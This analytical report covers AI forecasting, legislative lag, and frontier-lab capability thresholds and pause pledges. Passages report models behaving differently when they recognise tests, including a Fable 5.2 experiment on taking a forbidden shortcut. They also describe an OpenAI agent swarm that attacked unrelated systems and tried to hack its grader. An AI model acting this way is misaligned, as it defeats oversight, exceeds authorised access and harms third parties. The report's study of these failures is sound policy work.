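In the last row, the formula gives infinitely many doublings in 18 months. No real process can do that, so something would have to slow it down, but the formula contains no information about what or when.

For the first target, the choice between the two constant doubling times matters far more than whether the doubling time shrinks. The last three rows differ by less than three months, which is less than the effect of ordinary measurement error. If the true starting horizon were eight hours or 32, the 12-month estimate would become 16 or nine months. A forecaster could therefore predict quite accurately when the month-long horizon would arrive and still not know whether the career-long one was one year away or four.

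A 50% time horizon of one month would not settle the economic question, because the model would still fail at half of the tasks that take a person a month, or about 167 working hours. Suppose a manager spends 40 hours checking each project, and a person redoes the failures from scratch. The average project then takes 40 + 0.5 × 167, or about 124 hours of human work, which saves about a quarter. If checking takes 84 hours, the saving disappears. The bottlenecks that economists emphasise would also remain.

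The same milestone means more for AI research, where a computer can check many of the results. The AI Futures Project's original model used METR's coding horizons to estimate how much effective compute an Automated Coder would need. A month-long horizon could therefore move the model's forecast for an Automated Coder much earlier while barely changing an economist's GDP forecast, and both reactions could be reasonable.

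### Forecasts that survive a broken trend

A single date is of little use once the trend behind it has changed, but a range at least shows how far off the forecaster expects to be. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for AGI and that their medians were somewhat later. The two can differ because the median depends on the whole forecast. For example, someone might give 5 per cent to the years before 2027, 20 per cent to 2027, 15 to 2028 and 10 to 2029, and spread the rest thinly over later years. Their most likely year would be 2027, but their median would be the end of 2029, when the total reaches 50 per cent.

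Wide forecast ranges are justified even when experts agree. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, differences between experts explained only about half of the variation in forecasts. The other half came from each expert's own uncertainty, which would remain even if they all adopted the average view.

**Conditional forecasts** separate predictions about what AI will be able to do from predictions about the effects. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) gives the example of how a Democratic election victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Suppose an economist expects growth of 6 per cent if AI progress is rapid and 2.2 per cent otherwise, and gives rapid progress a 14 per cent chance. The overall forecast is 2.7 per cent. If new evidence raises that chance to 50 per cent, the overall forecast rises to 4.1 per cent, though the economist's two growth estimates stay the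 same.

The Forecasting Research Institute has begun to ask its panel conditional questions. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* lists a ten-year rise in life expectancy among the possible results of rapid progress. Only one condition ever comes true, so nobody can grade the forecasts for the others. Alexander says it is still an open question whether AI forecasters can handle conditional forecasts as well as ordinary ones.

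**Indicators agreed in advance** stop people from deciding afterwards which evidence counts. For instance, the institute's panel forecasts METR's time horizon and the share of American working hours in which people use generative AI. According to Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?*, the institute's experts expected that share to be 8 per cent in 2027 and 18 per cent in 2030. Traders on Manifold, a play-money prediction market, gave a 31 per cent chance that it would be below 15 per cent in 2030, and a 20 per cent chance that it would fall outside the listed ranges, which stop at 50 per cent.

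An indicator can help settle a disagreement only if the two sides expect different values for it. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, panellists who gave similar forecasts had very different reasons. Some thought high company valuations and data centre construction reflected a bubble, while others expected AI agents to raise companies' revenue without more staff. Another year of heavy investment would be consistent with both views, but the two groups would expect different revenue per employee at firms that *buy* AI.

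**Bets** make people specify an event precisely. But winnings are worth little after a catastrophe, and perhaps not much after an explosion of wealth, so someone who expects either has little reason to accept even a favourable bet. One solution is for the sceptic to pay the other side at the start and receive a larger sum back if nothing happens. The event still has to match the disagreement. Moll's bet against 15 per cent growth, described earlier, would not settle whether AI can double growth from 2.5 to 5 per cent.

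A forecaster's record is a weaker guide when the new questions differ from the old ones. Nardo (2026) argues in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that people who extrapolated straight lines on logarithmic charts predicted AI's abilities well, but that politics and the economy will increasingly determine what happens next. In a 2021 scenario for the years to 2026, Kokotajlo correctly predicted chatbots that reason by writing notes to themselves, and put the largest training run of 2024 at about 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, but most of the scenario's political and cultural predictions failed.

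### What to look for by the end of 2028

Three observations would help most, each testing a different part of the disagreement.

| Observation | If progress stays gradual | If research feedback takes over |
|---|---|---|
| Who does AI research at the leading companies | People still choose the questions and judge the results | AI does both, and outside experts accept the findings |
| Progress for a given amount of computing power | Steady or slowing | Faster each year |
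| Productivity at ordinary firms that use AI heavily | Rises slowly, mostly in newly built systems | May also rise slowly at first |

The first test is the most informative because the forecasts differ most on it. Mowshowitz would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody slowed development and there was still nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher by the end of 2028. Narayanan expects people to remain essential for the work between the tasks they delegate to AI.

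Achieving automated research by 2028 would change forecasters' opinions more than failing to achieve it. Suppose it has a 40 per cent chance of happening by then if growth above 15 per cent is coming this century, and a 5 per cent chance if it isn't. Because it is eight times as likely if that growth is coming, achieving it would raise the superforecasters' probability of such growth from 2.5 to 17 per cent, and the AI experts' from 25 to 73 per cent. Failure would lower them only to 1.6 and 17 per cent, because the growth could still come in the remaining 72 years of the century. Failure would be much stronger evidence against forecasts of automated research by 2027 or 2028.

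The second observation shows whether automated research speeds up further research or runs into diminishing returns. To check this, outsiders would need the companies' internal figures on training compute and capability.

The third separates people who agree about progress in the AI laboratories but disagree about what will happen in the rest of the economy. Overall GDP is a poor substitute for it while AI investment is booming. US growth of 2.5 per cent in 2028 would fit almost every view, but growth above 5 per cent would be hard for Acemoglu to explain unless the economy were recovering from a recession.

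Forecasters should also agree now on what would invalidate the test. Econbrowser notes that the largest cloud companies plan to raise annual investment to $500 billion above its 2026 level, and questions whether financial markets will keep funding it. If that money runs out, or governments limit development, slow progress in 2028 would not show that research feedback is weak.

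## Whether laws can keep pace

The complaint that law cannot keep up with technology is much older than AI. In *The Laws of Disruption* (2009), the business writer Larry Downes stated as a rule that technology changes exponentially, while social, economic and legal systems change incrementally. Lawyers call this the pacing problem. In a 2011 book of essays on the subject, Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, divided the problem into two parts: many laws assume that technology will stay roughly as it was when legislators wrote them, and the legislatures, agencies and courts that could update those laws have become slower.

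David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described a different difficulty in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Governments can easily change a technology when it is new, but they do not yet know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is obvious, industries and habits depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples was lead in petrol, which refiners and car makers had designed their products around. This problem, known as the Collingridge dilemma, would exist even if a legislature could act overnight, because it would still have to know which harm to prevent.

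The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, excerpted by the legal blog barnoldlaw (2026), applies a similar idea to AI, which it calls the "evidence dilemma". AI systems are quickly becoming more capable, but evidence about their risks arrives slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act early, or leave people exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Collingridge worried mainly about the consequences of acting late, and the evidence dilemma adds that some harm could come before anyone has good evidence of it. More testing may not solve this, because models can behave differently depending on the context in which they run, as AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* notes.

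A law can fall behind a technology because legislators are slow to pass it, because it takes a long time to come into force, or because its technical terms no longer fit the technology. Fixing one of these problems may not help with the others.

### Passing a law

As of 4 December 2026, the US Congress had passed no law regulating frontier AI, though its members had proposed many. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. They introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, about seven weeks later, a pace that *Congress moves at tech pace* calls fast for Congress on any issue. But in mid-September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the 11 had reached the House floor.

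Two stronger proposals followed. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares them with Trahan's revised version of FRONTIER. All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Senator Adam Schiff | Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
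| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | No binding federal safety standards | Approval required before release | Binding standards; Commerce Secretary can block release |
| Overrides stronger state laws | No | No | No |

Schiff announced MONITOR on 3 December, and SAFE AI is still a discussion draft. The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and any bill not enacted by then lapses, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to start again.

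Much of this delay has little to do with how fast AI changes. The June draft would have overridden many state AI laws. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered it the best federal framework anyone had proposed, but thought the override made it harmful overall. The July bill kept a narrower override, covering new state laws on outside audits, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to Policy Gradients. By December the sponsors had dropped it. Congress would have had the same argument about federal power even if AI were not changing. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, says that Congress also failed to act on social media, despite having had most of two decades to do so.

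The states have moved faster, partly by passing less demanding laws. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the frontier-AI bill SB 1047 in September 2024. State legislators then shifted from liability towards transparency (Carnegie Endowment, 2025), and Newsom signed the resulting bill, SB 53, a year later. It took effect in January 2026. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025. The governor signed an amended version that December, and it takes effect in January 2027. Illinois has since passed a similar law.

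These laws mainly require developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls this the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules. A requirement to publish a safety plan stays relevant as models improve, but it does little to ensure that the plan is good.

### Bringing a law into force

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. ChatGPT appeared about halfway between those dates, and legislators had to add rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) applies in stages, some of which the EU has since postponed. The dates in the table come from Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*.

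| Rules | Original date | Current date |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on the most harmful uses | 2 February 2025 | Unchanged |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| EU AI Office's enforcement powers | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

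The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the law that moved these dates, attributes the change to delays in both the technical standards that companies would follow to show compliance and the national bodies that would check them. The Commission proposed the postponement in November 2025, and it took effect on 27 July 2026, only six days before the main deadline it moved. Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026) notes that even where rules do apply, a country can't start enforcing them until it has set up its market surveillance authority.

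The postponement is weak evidence that Europe cannot regulate frontier AI, because the rules for developers of frontier models stayed on schedule. The delay mainly affects software that makes decisions about people's jobs, schooling or credit. The amending law also banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or realistic intimate images of people without their consent. That ban applied from 2 December 2026, just over a year after the Commission proposed the amendments, so the EU can act fairly quickly against a specific, visible harm. The rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, which need new standards and authorities, will have taken more than six and a half years from proposal to application.

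Most measures in the American SAFE AI bill would start 18 months after it became law, a delay that Hashim and colleagues call the bill's biggest problem. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the time horizon would double five times in that period, a 32-fold increase. If a model can complete tasks of two working days half the time, its successors after 18 months would complete tasks of about three working months at the same rate. The table applies the same calculation to other delays.

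| Delay | Growth in time horizon, doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| EU postponement for stand-alone high-risk systems, 16 months | 22-fold | 5-fold |
| SAFE AI waiting period, 18 months | 32-fold | 6-fold |
| The same, if Congress first takes a year to pass it, 30 months | 320-fold | 20-fold |
| EU AI Act from proposal to entry into force, 39 months | 1,800-fold | 48-fold |

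The right-hand column uses METR's original estimate. The columns differ so much that nobody drafting a bill today can know what kind of model it will first apply to.

A general rule goes out of date more slowly than these multiples suggest. A duty to test every model before release applies just as well to a model with a horizon 32 times longer, provided the regulator has suitable tests. A rule that names particular tests or abilities is much more likely to become outdated. The Commerce Secretary could also issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately, without waiting for the 18 months to pass.

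A shorter wait could also produce a regulator with too few staff to do the work. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed requirement for federal testing would have force only if the agency responsible, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has enough staff and tools to keep up with every frontier release.

Presidents can act faster than Congress. A White House task force has given frontier developers until 31 December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors, and Hashim and colleagues say MONITOR's approval system would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. A later president can revoke such measures just as quickly. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and President Trump revoked it less than 15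 months later.

### Definitions that go stale

The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses "systemic risk" and requires its developer to assess and reduce severe risks. California's SB 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶ FLOP. Legislators chose compute because a developer can estimate it before training begins, but nobody can measure a model's abilities until it exists.

The weakness is that better methods reduce the compute needed for any given ability. Suppose that a dangerous ability first appears in a model trained with exactly 10²⁵ FLOP, and that the compute needed for it then falls threefold a year. Three years later a developer needs only

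10²⁵ ÷ 3³ ≈ 4 × 10²³ FLOP,

which is 27 times below the threshold. The Commission's guidelines treat models above about 10²³ FLOP as general-purpose, so the developer would still owe some documentation, but not the assessment of severe risks.

A threefold fall is a reasonable central estimate. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that the compute needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, which is 2.8-fold a year. Gundlach and colleagues' figure of about 3-fold a year for better algorithms, which they derived from prices, is similar. The 95% interval in the 2024 study, a halving every five to 14 months, makes a large difference over three years:

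| Yearly fall in compute needed | After one year | After three years |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8-fold | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3-fold | 3 × 10²⁴ | 4 × 10²³ |
| 5.3-fold | 2 × 10²⁴ | 7 × 10²² |

All these rates predate the recent acceleration. By Cotra's reasoning, software at Anthropic may now be advancing about three times as fast as before. If software progress used to cut the compute needed threefold a year, it would now cut it 27-fold, and the threshold would weaken as much in one year as it does in three years in the example above. That figure is speculative, and other developers could not match that pace while Anthropic kept its methods secret.

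A fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are nowhere near the frontier. Outside estimates put GPT-4's training at about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, twice the EU's threshold of 10²⁵. With training compute growing fivefold a year, the largest models three years later would use about 250 times the threshold, and many unremarkable models would exceed it too. Whether this matters depends on the threshold's purpose. It still covers the most capable models of the day, though with some unnecessary paperwork, but it gets worse each year at covering every model that could help someone make a biological weapon.

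Revenue tests can also leave gaps. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the June draft in Congress counted a company as a frontier developer only if its gross revenue exceeded $50 million, so a start-up with billions from investors but no sales would not have counted. The state laws use revenue only to identify "large" developers, which have extra duties. The draft's definition of a critical safety incident was broader than the state laws' in one way, because it did not require that anyone be harmed, but it left out cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade controls.

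### Relying on laws that already exist

The gap may be somewhat smaller than it looks, because existing laws already apply to AI. A hospital that harms a patient through careless use of AI can face a negligence claim, and a fraudster who uses a chatbot commits fraud. Courts can extend such general principles to a new technology without waiting for a legislature. DLA Piper's *US Federal* explains that the June draft would have left state laws of "general applicability" alone. In the EU, a revised Product Liability Directive makes producers of software, including AI, liable for defects in products sold from 9 December 2026.

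General law still works well for harms that are common, limited in size and traceable to someone, but it does much less about rare and enormous ones. If a $1 trillion disaster would already cost a company far more than its total assets, the threat of a lawsuit gives it no extra incentive to prevent a $10 trillion one. Victims also have to prove who caused the harm, which is difficult if an AI agent acted in a way that neither its developer nor its user intended.

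SAFE AI addresses this last gap by making developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. Such a rule is hard to draft, and the Institute for Security and Technology complains that the proposal it reviewed states liability for severe harm as a single principle, without the workable standard that the rest of the scheme depends on.

### Leaving the details to a regulator

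Legislators can also write a broad duty into law and let an expert body update the specifics. The European Commission can change the 10²⁵ threshold without a new Act, and can designate a model below it as posing systemic risk. California's Department of Technology will review the definitions in the state's law every year from 2027, but it can only recommend changes to the legislature.

Andrew Freedman, the head of Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent checks on AI, would delegate further, to a competitive market of verifiers accountable for real-world results. In a statement supporting FRONTIER, carried by Capitol Releases, he says that writing perfect rules and "freezing them in place won't work".

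Delegation works well for updating outdated definitions, but it does less to shorten the time before a law takes effect, and can lengthen it. The AI Act left its technical detail to standards bodies and its enforcement partly to national authorities, and those were the two parts that ran late. In the United States, an agency also needs clear instructions from Congress. Since the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision in 2024, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an ambiguous statute, so a regulator that stretches an old law to cover a new kind of model is more likely to lose in court.

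Testing frontier models is a small job by regulatory standards, since there are only about five frontier companies by the Institute for Security and Technology's count. The institute suggests that government testers could be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch.

### Resilience instead of restriction

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that governments should try to get ahead of the technology. Their 2025 essay proposes addressing catastrophic risk mainly through resilience, which means strengthening society's ability to withstand and recover from harm, whatever its source. Examples include better cyber defences, screening orders for synthetic DNA, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers. They also want governments to fund research to reduce uncertainty about AI.

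They contrast this with non-proliferation, their term for limiting who can build or obtain powerful models. Such limits become harder to enforce as training gets cheaper, and they leave society dependent on a few companies whose failure would affect everyone. The essay argues that drastic measures to control a superintelligence would make things "much worse" if AI turns out to be a normal technology.

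Paul Ohm, a law professor who reviewed their work for Jotwell, infers from it that early laws against the dangers of superintelligence would have the wrong targets. He notes that the argument applies to bills like SB 1047 but not to laws against present harms such as deepfakes. Ohm mostly agrees with them, and thinks the burden of proof belongs on people who say AI is unlike any earlier technology. But he thinks they rely too heavily on resilience and say too little about the power of the companies that profit from AI.

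Collingridge reached a similar conclusion in 1980. He thought better forecasts would not solve his dilemma, and advised choosing technologies and policies that people can still easily correct if they prove mistaken. Resilience measures fit this advice because most of them are useful whichever forecast is right.

But resilience measures, like laws, can fall behind AI progress. A hospital can take months to install a security update, and a new vaccine has to go through trials. If models find weaknesses in software faster than its owners can fix them, a temporary limit on access to the models could give defenders time to catch up. Some harms are also impossible to recover from. Relying on resilience alone therefore makes much more sense if AI's effects spread over decades, as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, than if they arrive within a few years.

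### Recombinant DNA, aircraft and leaded petrol

Makrehchi observes that every earlier disruptive technology eventually became governable through new norms and institutions. "Eventually" has covered very different periods.

| Technology | First use | First national rules | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA | 1973 | 1976, US research guidelines | 3 |
| Powered aircraft | 1903 | 1926, US Air Commerce Act | 23 |
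| Leaded petrol | 1923 | 1973, US limits on lead content | 50 |
| AI chatbots | 2022 | 2025, EU duties for general-purpose models | 3 |

On this rough measure, AI law has arrived about as fast as law did in the quickest earlier case. The result depends on the starting point, because counting from GPT-2 in 2019 would double AI's figure from three years to six. The measure also ignores how much happens in each year, and far more has happened in three years of AI than in the first three years of flight. Still, governments have been slow to regulate AI mainly in comparison with the pace of AI progress.

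People who want scientists to act before the law does often cite **recombinant DNA** as a precedent. In July 1974, a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg asked researchers to stop certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. About 140 people, mostly scientists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 and agreed on stricter precautions for riskier experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these into guidelines in 1976. Congress considered several bills but passed none. The NIH began relaxing the guidelines in 1978, as evidence accumulated that the risks were lower than Berg's group had feared.

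Delegation worked here as its supporters hope it will. An expert body wrote rules within two years of the warning and loosened them when the evidence changed, so acting early did not lock in a mistake.

The NIH could do this because it paid for much of the research and could withdraw the money, and because few companies yet had a stake in the outcome. Private investors and customers pay for frontier AI, and the companies are direct rivals. The evidence on DNA was also reassuring, which let the NIH relax its rules. A regulator that has to tighten its rules on an industry earning over $100 billion a year faces much more resistance.

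**Aviation** is a better test of whether regulation can keep up with a changing technology. In 1926, Congress authorized federal officials to license pilots and certify aircraft. In 1958, two years after two airliners collided over the Grand Canyon and killed 128 people, it created what is now the Federal Aviation Administration, which can revise safety rules without a new statute. Investigators study each serious crash, and the agency can order airlines to fix every aircraft of the same type. Flying became extremely safe under this system, even though aircraft changed greatly.

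The FAA let Boeing's own employees carry out much of the certification work on the 737 MAX, including on a new flight-control system. That system contributed to two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, which killed 346 people. An AI verifier that depends on developers for its income could fail in the same way, so Freedman's market would need someone to oversee the verifiers. The FAA grounded the aircraft three days after the second crash, which illustrates how useful the emergency powers in SAFE AI could be.

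The comparison with aviation fails in three ways. Certifying a new airliner commonly takes five years or more, and the design then flies for decades, whereas AI companies replace their leading models within months. Aviation regulators learned from accidents that each killed at most a few hundred people, while a single failure in a widely used model could occur in millions of places at once. An airline can ground a faulty aircraft, but nobody can recall the copies of a model once its developer has published the weights.

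## Whether company safety thresholds and pace limits can work

While Congress debates, the developers of frontier models work mostly under rules they wrote themselves. These rules rely on capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a developer has promised extra safeguards. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all publish thresholds and use them in roughly the same way:

1. **Define a dangerous ability.** Examples are helping a novice make a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended computer networks and automating AI research.
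2. **Test for it.** Evaluators give each new model tasks that it could do only if it had the ability or was close to having it.
3. **Add safeguards or stop.** If the model does well, the developer adds protection, such as filters that block dangerous answers or tighter security against theft. If the protection isn't ready, the developer is supposed to hold the model back.

The third step usually means adding safeguards. OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "Critical", its highest level, for cyberattacks, but still released it in November 2026 with protections against misuse.

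Fast progress makes every step harder. Developers find their threshold definitions too vague and rewrite them just as new models approach the thresholds. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, notes that Anthropic replaced its simpler definitions with more detailed ones. The detail is useful, but rewriting definitions at that moment makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the standard has changed. Safeguards can also fail unnoticed. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), describes a gap in the company's automated filters for chemical and biological risks that lasted eleven months before Anthropic disclosed it.

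### Tests that run out of difficulty

Testing is having the most trouble keeping up. When Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, came out in January 2025, the best model scored 8 per cent. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 74.2 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2, though some of the gain came from the newer model's access to tools. The exam's makers have also issued a refined version with 1,000 questions, on which Claude Opus 5.5 scored 68 per cent in October.

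The UK AI Security Institute's hacking tests also became too easy for the best models within eight months. The institute builds simulated company networks, called cyber ranges, and asks models to break into them. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat a small, weakly defended range. On 1 December, the institute reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest range in every completed run, at a median cost of $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start, so the result doesn't show that they could break into a well-defended company. But because both models succeeded in every completed run, the range can't be used to tell which is better or to measure how much better the next model is.

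A safety policy needs an estimate of the most a model can do. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that companies justify releasing a model partly by arguing that its risk is below some level. If a model fails a test of an easy version of a dangerous task, it probably can't do the hard version, which supports that argument. Passing the test only shows that the model can do at least the easy version.

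METR (2026) ran into this limit in June, when it tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks to get a quick upper bound. The model solved some that no public model had solved before, and METR could not establish the bound. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment relied partly on earlier trends and information from Anthropic. METR had also seen the model misread subtle instructions and choose poor measures of success on an open-ended research task.

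Evaluators can measure higher levels of capability by testing models on problems that nobody has solved, such as the open questions in FrontierMath. Solving one would be impressive, but a model that failed could still be dangerous, because many dangerous tasks are far easier than an open problem in mathematics.

### How uncertainty grows near the top

A test's results become very imprecise even before models can solve all its tasks. METR estimated Claude Mythos Preview's 50% time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours, a more than sixfold range.

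Test suites have few 16-hour tasks, so each one strongly affects the estimate. If the estimate depended on ten such tasks and the model solved five, its 50% horizon would be 16 hours. METR found that the model's 80% horizon was about three hours, which shows how quickly its success rate falls as tasks get longer. Assuming the same rate of decline, solving six tasks instead of five would raise the 50% horizon to about 26 hours.

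A developer has to set its warning level well below the dangerous level. Suppose, for illustration, that a model becomes dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, and that the developer tests every three months and needs three more months to install safeguards. Models could then improve for up to six months after last scoring below the warning level.

| | Horizon doubles every 7 months | Every 3.6 months |
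|---|---|---|
| Growth in six months | 1.8-fold | 3.2-fold |
| Warning level if tests are exact | 88 hours | 50 hours |
| Warning level if the true horizon could be 3.4 times the estimate | 26 hours | 15 hours |

The factor of 3.4 is the ratio between METR's estimate for Mythos Preview and the top of its interval. Because progress is fast and the tests are this imprecise, the warning has to go off at less than a tenth of the dangerous level, and Mythos Preview would already have triggered it. A developer that sets its warning this low will treat almost every new model as dangerous, but one that sets it higher may find out too late that a model is dangerous.

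### Models that recognise tests

Test results are also less reliable if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. Anthropic looks for this by having an investigator examine the model's internal activity during simulated situations. A judge then scores how far the model treated each one as a test. cheema (2026) explains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that a score of 6 or more out of 10 means that awareness of being tested shaped a concrete choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema complains that Anthropic says little about whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

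*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small experiment that tempted Claude Fable 5.2 to take a forbidden shortcut. The model took it in 34 per cent of runs. When peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7 per cent. The same line barely affected the previous version, Fable 5.1, whose rate fell from 57 to 53 per cent.

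peralice did the work in a couple of days, in a single artificial environment, and calls it very tentative. If the effect is general, though, a test that the model recognises could understate its misbehaviour about fivefold. The problem is worst for tests of honesty and obedience. A model can't pretend to have a skill it lacks, so success on a hacking test is still informative, but a model that knows what evaluators want can behave well until they leave.

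### One threshold in 2026

Anthropic's threshold for automated research combines these difficulties. Under the company's safety policy, the threshold is reached when AI makes progress twice as fast as before, whether Anthropic observes the speed-up or only expects it.

| Date in 2026 | Who | Judgment |
|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Risk of catastrophe from automated research is very low |
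| After the February report | METR | Agrees, but finds the report's evidence inadequate |
| 14 August | Anthropic | Risk is low, and research is not yet going twice as fast |
| 5 November | METR | Risk was low, but July's models had plausibly crossed the early-warning threshold |
| 10 November | Anthropic | The threshold has been met |

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the February report's conclusion if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It agreed because of evidence that appeared after Claude Opus 4.6 came out, including METR's own tests. METR also criticised the staff survey and found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". The larger flaw was that Anthropic's argument concentrated on full automation and overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research before it could do the whole job, which had become the important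 question by the summer.

In August, Anthropic reported that Claude wrote a "large majority" of the code added to the company's main software. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), the company said AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. It had less evidence for that judgment than before because models had reached the top of its best task-based tests. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, the company rated the risk "low", but with noticeably less conviction than before.

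METR then reviewed the August report with access to a private version. It agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low, but thought the report understated the acceleration. The threshold, a doubling of the pace, was almost impossible to check precisely. If METR's main analysis of the AECI scores is read as a range of probabilities, it gives roughly a 40 per cent chance that the pace had more than doubled.

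Five days after METR's review, Anthropic said in a filing for its planned stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It based this conclusion on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". Investors can sue over misleading statements in such a filing, so companies have a strong reason to be careful about denying a risk.

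Nearly four months passed between the July models and the filing, long enough for the time horizon to more than double at METR's latest doubling time. The process did reach an answer, and outside reviewers helped correct the company's account, but the answer applied to models that Anthropic had already superseded.

### The promise to pause

In its original 2023 safety policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to make them safe. It dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in February 2026. The company argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research on the best models.

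*Time* reported that Anthropic's new policy still provided for a delay if its leaders believed both that the company was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", but wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely.

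Critics say Anthropic gave up its strongest promise shortly before it would have had to keep it. On 18 November, a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety called Anthropic "not a safe AI company" because the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers also cited the February decision. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including Steven Pinker, who doubts many of the larger claims about AI.

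Anthropic's argument about competitors is partly sound, since one company's pause would gain little time if others were close behind. But any company could use the same argument to escape any promise that put it at a disadvantage, and the remaining conditions depend on the judgment of Anthropic's own leaders. The company has since taken a more modest step. In late November it delayed pretraining of its next model by six weeks because of concerns about self-improvement, according to Faisal (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*. At METR's latest doubling time, the time horizon grows by about 30 per cent in six weeks.

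### Amodei's three steps

If no company can risk slowing down alone, the alternative is for all of them to slow down together. A pace limit is an agreed or legal cap on how fast or how far frontier models may advance. Amodei made the idea central to the debate in September 2026. He argued for acting now because of the recent acceleration and an incident in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task, including those of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. The agents also tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei feared that within six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet, potentially causing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

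He had thought calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about controlling stronger ones. Studying them would have been like learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models can deceive and cheat, so he believes that an extra year or two spent studying them would greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps:

- **Embedded evaluators.** Each company gives outside experts the same kind of continuing access as employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Bank supervisors sometimes work inside banks in this way. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
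- **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help where the law gets in the way.
- **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify them.

In November he proposed turning parts of this into law, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement.

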